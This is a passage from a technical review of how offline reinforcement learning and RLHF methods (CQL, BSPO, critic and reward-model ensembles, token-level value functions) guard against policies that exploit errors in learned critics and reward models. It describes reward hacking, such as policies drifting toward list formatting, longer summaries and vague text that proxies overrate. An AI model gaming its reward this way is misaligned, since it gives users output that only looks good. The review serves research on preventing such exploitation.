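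BEAR can't apply the rule exactly because it doesn't know π_b, so it limits the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between a sample of the policy's actions and a sample of the behavior policy's. MMD is small when actions from different samples are about as similar as actions from the same sample. BEAR raises the penalty whenever MMD exceeds a chosen limit. When Wu and colleagues ran BEAR with the recommended limit, the penalty kept rising and the policy almost never met the limit. They concluded that BEAR was in effect using a strong penalty on the actor, so its results don't cleanly test the support rule.

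### Lowering the critic's estimates

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* leaves the actor free and changes the critic. Its method, CQL, adds a term to the critic's usual training loss:

α × (E[Q(s, a) for actions from π] − E[Q(s, a) for recorded actions]) + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

Minimizing the first term lowers estimates for actions the policy prefers and raises them for recorded actions. When a table stores the values, setting the derivative to zero gives

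Q(s, a) = target − α × (π(a | s)/π_b(a | s) − 1)

If the policy takes an action 50 times as often as the behavior policy does, the action's estimated value therefore falls by 49α. If both take it equally often, the estimate doesn't change. Averaged over the policy's actions, the reduction is α times the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the behavior policy.

In the example, the penalty lowers the estimated value of always taking B by 9α, of always taking C by 999α, and of always taking A by only 0.11α. With α = 0.1, the estimated values are 9.1 for B, −84.9 for C and 2.0 for A, so the actor correctly chooses B. It does so for any α between about 0.005 and 0.9. With α = 1, B drops to 1.0 and A to 1.9, and the actor goes back to copying the demonstrator.

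For a large enough α, CQL's average estimate under the policy is no higher than the policy's true value. The required α shrinks as the dataset grows, because it only has to outweigh the random errors in the data. The guarantee covers only the average, so CQL may overestimate actions that are common in the data. A simpler version, without the term that raises the estimates for recorded actions, would put every estimate below the true value but underestimate good actions more than necessary.

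Methods of this type can still be too pessimistic. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine a conservative critic with targets that use several consecutive recorded steps, which brings the estimates closer to the behavior policy's values. They report less underestimation and consistently better results than one-step methods on standard offline tasks.

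### Results on simulated robots

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated robots. For each robot, they partially trained a policy online, added different kinds of noise to its actions, and recorded five datasets of a million transitions each. They tuned the learning rate and the strength of the constraint separately for each method and robot. The table shows each method's average score over the five datasets. SAC is a standard online algorithm that isn't constrained to the data, and BCQ is Fujimoto and colleagues' original batch-constrained method.

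| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partially trained policy, without noise | 1,241 | 4,206 | 1,202 | 1,439 |
| SAC | −918 | 5,883 | 453 | 140 |
| Imitation | 1,251 | 3,908 | 559 | 1,205 |
| BCQ | 1,781 | 5,559 | 1,603 | 1,959 |
| BEAR | 2,015 | 5,326 | 1,476 | 2,536 |
| BRAC, KL penalty on the actor only | 2,233 | 6,074 | 2,040 | 2,860 |
| BRAC, KL value penalty | 2,561 | 6,169 | 2,389 | 3,096 |
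| BRAC, MMD value penalty | 2,684 | 6,300 | 2,036 | 3,090 |

Without a constraint, SAC failed on every robot except HalfCheetah. Value penalties did better in most cases than penalties on the actor alone, as one would expect if bootstrapped errors matter. BEAR's Hopper average includes a score of 0 on one dataset, but its average on the other four, 1,845, is still below those of the BRAC variants.

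The choice of divergence made little difference. KL and Wasserstein distance (another measure of how far apart two distributions are) worked about as well as MMD, and brief tests of divergences designed for support matching showed no clear benefit. Wu and colleagues suspect that noise in these datasets mostly made the robots visit more varied states, without adding much variety to the actions taken in each state. If so, matching probabilities and matching support would have nearly the same effect. They expected the distinction to matter more in settings such as contextual bandits, which include the one-step form of RLHF.

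Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. The datasets cover three robots and were collected by random, partly trained and expert policies, and mixtures of them. Scores are normalized so that random behavior gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Summed over the datasets, TD3+BC scored 979.3, compared with 595.3 for imitation, 764.3 for CQL and 974.6 for Fisher-BRC, a more complex method that first trains a separate model of the behavior policy. Training took 39 minutes with TD3+BC, more than two hours with Fisher-BRC and more than four with CQL. When Fujimoto and Gu removed the imitation term, performance collapsed on nearly all datasets except some of the random ones.

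Some of these comparisons are less reliable than others. The CQL code scored lower than originally reported. One version of BRAC totaled only 284.1, but Fujimoto and Gu copied its scores from earlier work without running or tuning it. That version scored 3.8 on expert HalfCheetah data, where imitation scored 105.2, which suggests that its penalty strength was badly chosen. Wu and colleagues had found that proper tuning may matter more than the choice of method.

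On HalfCheetah data collected by a random policy, imitation scored 2.0 and TD3+BC 10.2, while CQL scored 21.7 and Fisher-BRC 32.2. These scores are consistent with the three-action example, since TD3+BC pulls its policy toward the random actions in the data. But the algorithms also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that pull.

A constraint on actions also doesn't fully control which states the policy reaches. Fujimoto and Gu found that all the offline methods they tested, including their own, produced policies whose results varied widely between episodes, while policies trained online were much more consistent. They suspect that the offline policies enter unfamiliar states and generalize badly there.

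### A support constraint for language models

In RLHF, the usual KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy, whose outputs may differ from the responses used to train the reward model. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, instead apply a support constraint based on the reward model's training data. They treat each token as an action and define the behavior policy as the distribution of next tokens in those data. A token is supported if the behavior policy gives it a positive probability after the preceding text, and a response is supported if all its tokens are.

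To test whether the distinction between supported and unsupported responses predicts the proxy's errors, the researchers collected responses during ordinary PPO training and compared each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91 percent of comparisons for supported responses and 58.10 percent for unsupported ones. Random guessing would give 50 percent. Two more runs with different random seeds gave 71.56 percent for supported responses and 62.25 percent for unsupported ones, and 74.81 and 59.01 percent, respectively.

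The gap is large in all three runs, but unfamiliar tokens may not explain all of it. Unsupported responses became more common later in training, when the policy had also had more time to find responses that the proxy overrates. Comparing supported and unsupported responses from the same stage of training would separate the two effects better.

Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), changes the Bellman equation to

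Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[Q(s′, a′)] if π_b(a | s) > 0

Q(s, a) = Q_min otherwise

Q_min is the lowest possible return, r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest reward. An unsupported token gets this value even if the reward model would score the finished response highly.

Bootstrapping then passes the penalty back to earlier tokens. Suppose that after some supported token, the policy has a 10 percent chance of choosing an unsupported token with a value of −15, and the expected reward is otherwise 3. Ignoring discounting, the first token is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−15) = 1.2, so the policy learns to avoid wording that tends to lead to unsupported tokens. Once the policy stops choosing them, the first token's value returns to 3, and the penalty no longer distorts choices among supported responses. A KL penalty, by contrast, keeps penalizing any change in probabilities, even between two well-supported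 responses.

Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values, repeated updates improve the policy until it is the best one, as measured by the reward model, that uses only supported tokens. The theorem guarantees a high true reward only if the reward model is accurate on supported responses.

### Deciding which tokens have support

A language model computes its next-token probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so every token would satisfy the rule π_b(a | s) > 0. BSPO instead counts a token as unsupported if its predicted probability is at most 0.0001. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary would give each one about 0.00003, which is below this threshold.

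The probabilities come from the reward model itself. Dai and colleagues keep the underlying language model's next-token output alongside the score and train both together on the comparisons, giving next-token prediction a weight of 0.01. This adds little computation and hardly affects the accuracy of the scores. For unsupported tokens, they use a fixed value of −15.

Thresholds of 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001 all prevented overoptimization in the tests. Improvement was slower with 0.001, perhaps because the rule rejected acceptable tokens, and with 0.0000001, perhaps because it missed some unfamiliar ones. Longer responses are more likely to contain a wrongly rejected token. If the rule wrongly rejects one acceptable token in 2,000, about 14 percent of 300-token responses contain at least one.

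Because the threshold applies to each token separately, it can also accept responses that are unfamiliar as a whole. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1 percent, passes easily, although the behavior policy would produce that exact response with probability 10^−200. This alone doesn't make the response bad, since most specific long texts are improbable. But a per-token threshold can't rule out unusual combinations of ordinary words, such as excessive repetition or padding.

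### BSPO against other methods

Dai and colleagues used a gold model with 8 billion parameters to label 30,000 comparisons, then trained proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those comparisons. The policy was the language model Alpaca-7B. They compared BSPO with ordinary PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, a method that holds the proxy score near a chosen limit, and two ways of combining four reward models in an ensemble.

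With all three proxies, BSPO's gold score kept rising during training and ended higher than the other methods' scores. Most of the other methods, including the ensembles, still overoptimized. Runs with different KL penalties began to lose gold reward as they diverged, while BSPO continued to improve at larger divergences. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty only changed how far the policy moved, but the BSPO result suggests that a constraint based on the reward model's data can also improve the direction in which it moves. BSPO also kept the number of unsupported tokens low, which was expected because it penalizes them directly.

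Another experiment used a reward model trained on an existing preference dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows each method's win rate against the starting model at two points in training. The ensemble method uses the lowest score from several reward models.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 53.2% | 51.8% |
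| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

At the end of training, BSPO also beat PPO in 63.1 percent of direct comparisons and the ensemble in 56.8 percent. Another language model judged these comparisons, so they are only moderate evidence about human preferences, and the experiment had no KL-penalized baseline. When the researchers added 15 percent noise to the preference labels, every method's gold score dropped, but BSPO still did best.

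### Errors within the data

A constraint can't correct a score that is wrong within the data. In the three-action example, suppose the critic also overrates A, the demonstrator's usual choice, at 12. All three constraints then let the actor choose A over B, and matching probabilities even encourages it. Likewise, BSPO doesn't discourage flattery if the recorded comparisons favor it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and assume a well-trained reward model. Even for supported responses, their proxy disagreed with the gold model in about a quarter of comparisons, which leaves many errors for the policy to exploit.

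If a new prompt is unlike anything in the reward model's training data, the reward model may not be able to judge any response to it reliably. Every available answer is then poorly supported, even under a support constraint. Dai and colleagues leave this case to future work.

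## Do ensembles protect reward models as well as critics?

So far, ensembles have protected critics better than they have protected reward models. An ensemble is several models trained to make the same prediction, and a learner can treat disagreement among them as a sign that the prediction is unreliable. On simulated robots, actors trained on the lowest estimate from many critics have matched or beaten actors constrained to stay close to the data. Small ensembles of reward models also reduce overoptimization, but their members often make the same mistakes, and a policy can exploit those that all of them share.

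### Taking the lowest of many critics

Online actor-critic algorithms often train two critics and use the lower of their two estimates, which offsets some of the usual overestimation. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, asked what happens offline if the number of critics grows from 2 to N. Their method, SAC-N, trains every critic toward the same target:

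r + γ × min Q_j(s′, a′), with the minimum taken over critics j = 1, …, N

The actor also maximizes the lowest estimate. (SAC adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, left out here.)

If the critics' estimates for an action follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest of N estimates averages m − cσ, where c is 0.56 for 2 critics, 1.16 for 5, 2.51 for 100 and 3.04 for 500. This downward bias is the selection bias from the earlier examples with its sign reversed, so using the lowest estimate works against the overestimation caused by the actor choosing the highest-rated action. Suppose a recorded action has an average estimate of 10 with σ = 0.1, and an overrated, unrecorded action has an average estimate of 13 with σ = 2. With 2 critics, the lowest estimates average 9.9 and 11.9, and the actor usually picks the overrated action. With 100 critics, they average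 9.7 and 8.0, and the actor picks the recorded one.

This is the pessimistic learner of the earlier theorems, but it uses disagreement instead of a proven error bound. We therefore have to check whether disagreement is large where the errors are large. On data from a partly trained HalfCheetah policy, An and colleagues compared the average estimate of 10 critics with the lowest estimate. Throughout training, the gap was much larger for random actions than for the behavior policy's actions, and this contrast grew with more critics.

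They then tested the method on 18 D4RL datasets from three simulated robots. The Hopper column below shows results on data from a policy about a third as good as an expert. EDAC is their improved version of SAC-N.

| Method | Average over 18 datasets | Hopper, medium data |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 49.9 | 54.1 |
| SAC with 2 critics | 16.2 | 0.8 |
| CQL | 73.7 | 61.9 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 | 100.3 |
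| EDAC | 85.2 | 101.6 |

The CQL scores come from An and colleagues' own runs, and CQL's original paper reports 86.6 on the Hopper data. Even so, the improvement over two critics is large. SAC-N and EDAC also chose actions at a wider range of distances from the recorded ones than CQL did. A penalty based on disagreement lets the actor use an unfamiliar action if all the critics rate it highly, whereas a constraint to the data discourages that action however the critics rate it.

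Very small datasets were harder. Trained on only 25 human demonstrations of turning a pen with a robotic hand, SAC-N scored 9.5, imitation 25.8 and EDAC 52.1.

### Why Hopper needed hundreds of critics

SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics to reach its reported scores on some Hopper datasets. On datasets that recorded a policy's whole training history, five or fewer were enough, probably because that data contained a variety of good and bad actions.

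According to An and colleagues, so many critics are needed because their slopes are similar. If three critics agree exactly on a recorded action and their estimates rise with slopes of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 in some direction, then half a unit away the estimates have risen by 2.45, 2.50 and 2.55. The critics still agree closely and even the lowest estimate has risen, so the actor moves that way. If the slopes are instead −5, 0 and 5, the lowest estimate falls by 2.5 and the actor stays. More generally, disagreement at a distance k from a recorded action is about k times the standard deviation of the slopes. When the slopes are nearly equal, adding critics is an inefficient remedy, since going from 5 to 500 raises the multiplier c only from 1.16 to 3.04.

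EDAC changes the slopes directly by adding a term to the critics' training loss that penalizes the cosine similarity between their action gradients at recorded actions. Cosine similarity is 1 for gradients that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, so the term pushes the critics to disagree as soon as the actor leaves the data. With this term, EDAC needed fewer than 50 critics on Hopper, about a tenth of the previous number.

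An and colleagues also found that SAC-N did better when its critics' gradients were less aligned. This correlation is weak evidence that gradients matter, because they measured the lowest similarity among all pairs of critics, which tends to fall in larger ensembles just because they have more pairs. EDAC's results with few critics are better evidence.

Slopes are only part of the explanation, because some of the 500 critics were probably also making up for short training. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2022) left out the diversity term and instead raised the number of transitions per update from 256 to 10,000, with a larger learning rate. It never needed more than 50 critics, and its average over nine datasets, 93.4, equaled EDAC's. On two datasets, the paper also trained ordinary SAC-N for 10 million steps instead of one million. With the same number of critics,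 SAC-N eventually matched the large-batch version's ratio of disagreement on random actions to disagreement on recorded ones. The ratio rises with longer training because disagreement on recorded actions levels off, while disagreement on random ones keeps growing for a long time.

### Shared training targets

SAC-N and EDAC train every critic toward one shared target, but Ghasemipour and colleagues argued in 2022 that critics in an ensemble should not share targets. Suppose a recorded action earns no reward and leads to a state where the actor prefers an unfamiliar action, which three critics value at 4, 8 and 12. If each critic learns from its own estimate (ignoring discounting), they also value the recorded action at 4, 8 and 12, so their disagreement carries over to it. If they all learn from the lowest estimate, all three value the recorded action at 4. That value is low, but because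 the critics agree on it, there is no disagreement to indicate that it depends on an unfamiliar action.

The shared target then subtracts a separate penalty at every step. Suppose the critics disagree by σ in every state and their errors at different steps are independent. With separate targets, the errors partly cancel along a path, and at γ = 0.99 the lowest estimate for a recorded action is about 7cσ below the average. With shared targets, the penalties add up to 99cσ.

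Sharing targets can also make estimates too high. Suppose each critic is a straight line fitted to two recorded actions, at positions 0 and 1, that are each worth 10. If a pessimistic target lowers the value at 0 to 8, the line through 8 and 10 predicts 12 for an unrecorded action at position 2. All the critics fit the same two targets, so they all predict 12, and the actor gets no sign of the error from disagreement between them. Real critics are more flexible than lines, and SAC-N's scores show that shared targets can work well on these robots. But shared targets make it harder to interpret disagreement as uncertainty about long-term value.

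### Calibrating the penalty

Disagreement also has no natural scale, so a standard deviation of 0.5 may be alarming in one task and trivial in another. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) tries to calibrate it on held-out data. The method builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids scoring unrecorded actions during training. IQL estimates a state's value as lying between the average and the highest value of the actions recorded there, and a higher setting τ moves the estimate closer to the highest. UNIQ holds out a fifth of the data and measures how far its value estimates violate the Bellman equation there. It then divides the ensemble's disagreement in each state by the 90th percentile of those errors and uses a lower τ where the result is large.

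Across nine D4RL datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC. There is little evidence that the calibration caused the improvement over IQL. Dividing by a single number rescales every state equally and guarantees nothing about any particular state. UNIQ also subtracts κ times the disagreement from its targets, with κ chosen separately for each task. On Hopper replay data, one run scored 58.1 with κ = 0 and 13.7 with κ = 1.

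The paper reports that removing calibration lowered the score on that dataset from 59.3 to 16.1. But its appendix shows that the run without calibration used κ = 1, and the calibrated version did no better at that setting. A version with a single value model, and therefore no disagreement, averaged 59.1 on four test tasks, against 59.4 for the full method. All these ablations used one random seed.

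Upadhyay's comparison table, compiled from published reports, also lists a score of 40.8 for SAC-N on the medium Hopper data, whereas An and colleagues reported 100.3. The success of a large critic ensemble evidently depends on implementation details.

### Three ways to combine reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, brought the idea to RLHF. They compared three ways to turn the scores R₁, …, R_k of several reward models into one reward:

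mean: the average of the scores

worst case: min R_i

uncertainty-weighted: the average of the scores − λ × their variance

Suppose five reward models give a strange response scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give an ordinary response 1.5. The strange response ranks higher by mean score, 2 to 1.5, but lower by worst-case score, 1 to 1.5. It also ranks lower by uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus λ times the variance. Its variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 it scores 0, while the ordinary response still scores 1.5. Averaging only dilutes one model's error, while the other two rules can cancel it. However, the variance penalty is sensitive to scale. Doubling every score doubles the mean and the minimum but quadruples the variance, so a λ that suits one set of reward models may be wrong for another.

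Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 1.4 billion and, in most experiments, proxies of 44 million. The five members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same comparisons, differing only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. Because human labelers often disagree, the researchers also ran versions with 25 percent of the labels flipped.

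In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three ensemble rules (mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted) improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by roughly 30 percent with clean labels and up to 75 percent with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably hurting performance, and in one set of runs with noisy labels the gold score remained stable for 10,000 steps. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse.

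When the policy maximized the ensemble's mean reward, the variance among the reward models rose almost threefold during training with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. With a variance penalty and noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20 percent. A policy trained on the mean thus drifts toward responses on which the reward models disagree, much as an actor drifts toward actions whose values are poorly estimated.

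Four members performed noticeably better than three, and five about the same as four. Coste and colleagues concluded that larger ensembles would bring diminishing returns. That may be right for members this similar, but SAC-N's results on Hopper suggest that a plateau at five doesn't rule out gains at much larger sizes.

### Pretraining seeds and shared errors

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, suspected that reward models built on one pretrained model are too similar. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), varying only the random seed and, with it, the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each of the five with five more seeds, producing 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing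 summaries that are factually consistent with a news article.

Preference comparisons determine only the differences between a reward model's scores, so two models can agree on every difference while one scores every response 50 points higher. The minimum then always comes from the lower-scoring model, and the variance is large despite the agreement. Critics don't have this problem because the recorded rewards anchor their scale. Before combining any scores, Eisenstein and colleagues gave the preference models a common zero by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

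The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, accuracy on the Reddit task averaged 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But on the Reddit and assistant tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed gave much higher scores to each other's choices. Reinforcement learning lowered the agreement further, especially with a weak KL penalty. Good accuracy on ordinary comparisons is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will score the responses that optimization produces.

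When the largest reward models were used to choose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the win rate against the starting policy was 85.3 percent for an average single model, 87.3 percent for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90 percent for one with different pretraining seeds. Each ensemble averaged its five members' scores. The rule for combining scores mattered little overall, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. In Coste and colleagues' results with noisy labels, by contrast, pessimistic rules had a clear advantage.

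In reinforcement learning, an evaluator's score sometimes fell while the training objective still rose. This happened most often with single models, and in many cases with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. With ensembles whose members were pretrained differently, it happened only when the members had 220 million parameters. On the factual summaries, both types of ensemble helped only slightly.

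The remaining failures came from errors shared by the ensemble members. Training an assistant against an ensemble of differently pretrained reward models raised the share of answers formatted as lists to about 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the posts. Policies rewarded for factual consistency wrote short, vague summaries with fewer numbers, which are hard to contradict. Policies trained against the individual members showed the same patterns.

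Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles are known to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but to underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same direction. In the Reddit comparisons, for example, people preferred slightly longer summaries. A reward model can learn this trend from any starting point, so every member of an ensemble may come to overrate length.

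### An error that every member shares

Some arithmetic shows how quickly shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose the error in each member's score has a variance of 1. A part with variance 0.75 is the same for all members, and the remaining 0.25 is independent, so the members differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.5. If an output has a shared error of +2, the lowest score overrates it on average by

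5 members: 2 − 1.16 × 0.5 = 1.42

500 members: 2 − 3.04 × 0.5 = 0.48

Removing the error entirely would take roughly 20,000 members. Taking the mean leaves the full error of 2, however many members there are. A shared error this large isn't rare after a search, since the largest among 100 equally good outputs averages about 2.2.

Whether the remaining error does harm depends on the alternatives. Suppose the overrated output is really worth −1 and the alternative is a familiar output worth 0, with no shared error and a spread of only 0.1 between members. With 5 members, the lowest score averages 0.42 for the overrated output and −0.12 for the familiar one, so the policy prefers the wrong output. With 500 members, the averages are −0.52 and −0.30, and the policy prefers the right one. If the shared error is 3 instead of 2, even 500 members aren't enough. The ensemble helps only because its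 members differ more on the overrated output, which was also the condition for the dropout minimum to work in the chatbot experiment.

For a critic, bootstrapping magnifies any remaining error. If the selected action in every state keeps an excess of 1.42, the recorded actions' values are about 140 too high at γ = 0.99, and an excess of 0.48 still adds about 48. But if the penalty is larger than the shared error, bootstrapping lowers the values of paths through unfamiliar actions just as strongly. SAC-N's high scores therefore suggest that its critics' disagreement was large compared with their shared errors, at least for the actions that mattered. The critics are also small enough to train by the hundred. In An and colleagues' tests on Hopper, a training step with 500 critics took about twice as long as a step with two.

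Reward models have billions of parameters, and nobody is likely to pretrain 500 of them for one ensemble. Developers would gain more from making the members' errors less alike. Different pretraining seeds help somewhat, and training members on different human judgments might help more, though judgments with a common bias would still produce a common error. EDAC's diversity term doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on small, continuous changes to an action, and a token can't change by a small amount. Developers could apply a similar term to the vectors that represent tokens, but it would create disagreement only in the directions it covers.

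### Merged and mixture-of-experts reward models

More recent work tries to get the benefit of an ensemble from a single model. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) use a mixture of experts, a network with several versions of a layer (the experts) and a small router that chooses which of them process each token. They make eight copies of some layers of a fine-tuned language model. One copy is always active, with a weight of 0.75, and the router activates two, four or six of the other seven. After training on preferences, they average the copies' parameters to get a single ordinary reward model.

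In PPO runs with reward models of 1.1 billion parameters, the gold score rose early and then collapsed under an ordinary reward model. Under the merged model, it peaked higher and then declined, but finished well above the ordinary model's score. With four or six active experts, the merged model also generally outperformed WARM, which averages the weights of separately trained reward models, and Coste and colleagues' three rules applied to four reward models.

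Some of the merged model's advantage in this comparison may come from replacing a badly trained model. The ordinary reward model chose the preferred answer in only 44.6 percent of test pairs from a standard helpfulness dataset, which is worse than chance, while the merged model reached 57.6 percent. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated, so it could share their errors. Merging also had mixed effects. With six active experts, the gold score generally kept rising under the unmerged mixture but peaked and then fell under the merged model.

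A merged model also produces only one score, so a penalty can't use disagreement between models. If averaging weights has about the same effect as averaging outputs, merging resembles the mean rule and doesn't correct errors the models share. Shared errors are likely in Fu and Xue's copies because they all start from the same weights. Fu and Xue describe merging as an approximation inspired by ensembles and acknowledge that some reward hacking remains. In Dai and colleagues' 2025 experiments, overoptimization still occurred with ensembles of four reward models, which also suggests that a few similar members aren't enough.

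### How comparable the results are

The critic experiments have a better measure of success. An and colleagues ran each policy in the simulator and added up the real rewards. Researchers who study reward models usually judge results with another model, which may share the errors they're looking for. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their main evaluator on the same human comparisons as their ensembles. When they used a separate language model that hadn't been trained on those comparisons, they found more cases in which further optimization lowered quality. Coste and colleagues avoided this problem by using the gold model to define the labels, but their design probably understates overoptimization, as Gao and colleagues' does.

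This difference may explain part of the disagreement between the two reward-model papers. Coste and colleagues used artificial labels and mostly followed a policy through a single training run as it moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their tasks and trained a new policy to near convergence for each KL weight. They point out that a policy still in training may not have found the best way to raise its reward at a given divergence, so stopping early can hide exploitation.

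Ensembles also had much more room to improve results with critics than with reward models. An actor with two critics scored 0.8 on the medium Hopper data, so the robot could hop only with better protection from exploitation. Optimizing against a single reward model already produced summaries that beat the starting policy's 85 percent of the time. The critic papers also mainly report final scores, and a score near 100 shows that a policy is good but not whether it was better earlier in training.

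A direct comparison would require measuring how much of their error ensemble members share on the outputs the trained policy chooses. For critics, researchers could estimate this by running the policy and comparing each critic's prediction with the actual return, but for reward models they would need new human judgments of the optimized responses. Eisenstein and colleagues report how strongly their reward models' rankings correlate, but this doesn't measure shared error, because models also agree when they are both right.

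## Can token-level value functions be exploited?

Token-level value functions can be exploited, but the risk depends on how developers use them. A token-level value function scores a partly written response after each token, usually by predicting the reward of the finished response. PPO uses these scores as a baseline to make training less noisy, which gives the policy little opportunity to exploit errors in them. A search guided by the scores tends to select text whose scores are too high. The risk is greatest when the scores are part of the reward, because training then changes the policy's weights to raise the scores.

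Training a language model with a token-level critic is more like training a robot than one-step RLHF is. A 1,000-token response becomes 1,000 decisions instead of one, and errors can accumulate across them.

### The baseline in PPO

PPO samples responses and adjusts each token's probability according to how well the response turned out. Before each adjustment, it subtracts a baseline from the return. The baseline is the critic's estimate for the text before the token, and the difference is called the advantage.

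Suppose the next token is A or B with equal probability, and the response's reward is 11 after A and 9 after B. Training adjusts A's logit, the raw score from which the model computes the token's probability. If b is the baseline, sampling A changes the logit by 0.5 × (11 − b), and sampling B changes it by −0.5 × (9 − b), both multiplied by the learning rate.

| Baseline | Change after sampling A | Change after sampling B | Average change |
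|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 13 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The correct baseline, 10, removes all the noise in this case. A critic that overrates the text by 3 points makes the updates noisier but doesn't change how much they favor A on average.

PPO implementations usually rely on the critic more than this. To reduce noise further, they use generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which replaces part of the observed return with the critic's estimate for the text after the token. If that estimate is 3 points too high after B, B can look better than A. The policy will produce B more often, but training on the rewards of those responses will lower the critic's estimate, just as the first agent's own experience corrected its critic in the Hopper experiments. This does not correct the reward model's errors.

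Several newer methods do not use a learned critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. VinePPO estimates the value of a partial response by having the current policy finish it several times and averaging the rewards. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), this avoids the bias of a learned value network.

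The other reason for dropping the critic is to save computation. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared GAE with GRPO and two other methods that have no value network. All four performed similarly for the first 150 training steps. GAE learned a little more slowly and was slightly more stable near the end, but its forward and backward passes took about 30 percent more time. Dropping the critic does little against exploitation, though, because the policy still maximizes the same reward.

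### Choosing tokens by their value

A value function can also steer a language model without changing its weights. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the probability of each whole response by e^(r/β), but there are far too many responses to do this directly. A value function makes it possible to work one token at a time:

V(text) = average of e^(r/β) over the ways the reference policy might finish the text

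P(next token) ∝ π_ref(next token) × V(text with that token added)

Suppose the reference policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are 1 and 6. Multiplying each token's probability by its value gives 0.8 and 1.2, so the guided model picks the first token 40 percent of the time and the second 60 percent. If the values are exact, this procedure samples from the distribution that RLHF is meant to reach.

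Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), an offline reinforcement learning method from 2022, learns a critic from recorded text with implicit Q-learning and uses the critic's scores to adjust the language model's token probabilities. Controlled decoding, from 2024, can either reweight single tokens or sample several blocks of text and keep the one with the highest estimated value.

These methods don't change the language model's weights, so the model can't gradually learn what the value function overrates. But each token choice is another chance to pick something the value function overrates, as in offline reinforcement learning. Developers also typically train the value function on text completed by the reference policy, while the guided model's text becomes less and less typical of that policy.

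### How small errors add up over a long response

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) shows how a small error at each token can greatly change the final distribution. In its example, the reference policy writes H tokens, choosing each uniformly at random from a, b and c. The goal is to sample from its responses that contain no c, so a and b should be equally common. After h tokens without a c, the true value is the chance of finishing without one, (2/3)^(H−h).

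Suppose the value function is correct except that it overrates the text by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest token is a. The guided model then chooses a with probability

(1 + ε) / (2 + ε)

With ε = 0.1, this is 52.4 percent instead of 50. A response of 400 tokens contains 209.5 a's on average instead of 200, about one standard deviation more. With 10,000 tokens, the average is 5,238 instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations more. The shift in standard deviations is proportional to √H and, for small errors, to ε. Someone shown a response from either the correct or the distorted distribution could tell which one it came from about 68 percent of the time at 400 tokens and 99 percent at 10,000.

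All these responses are still acceptable because none contains a c, so this isn't overoptimization. The failure is more serious if the method always takes the token with the highest estimated value, because the same 10 percent error then produces a response made up entirely of a's.

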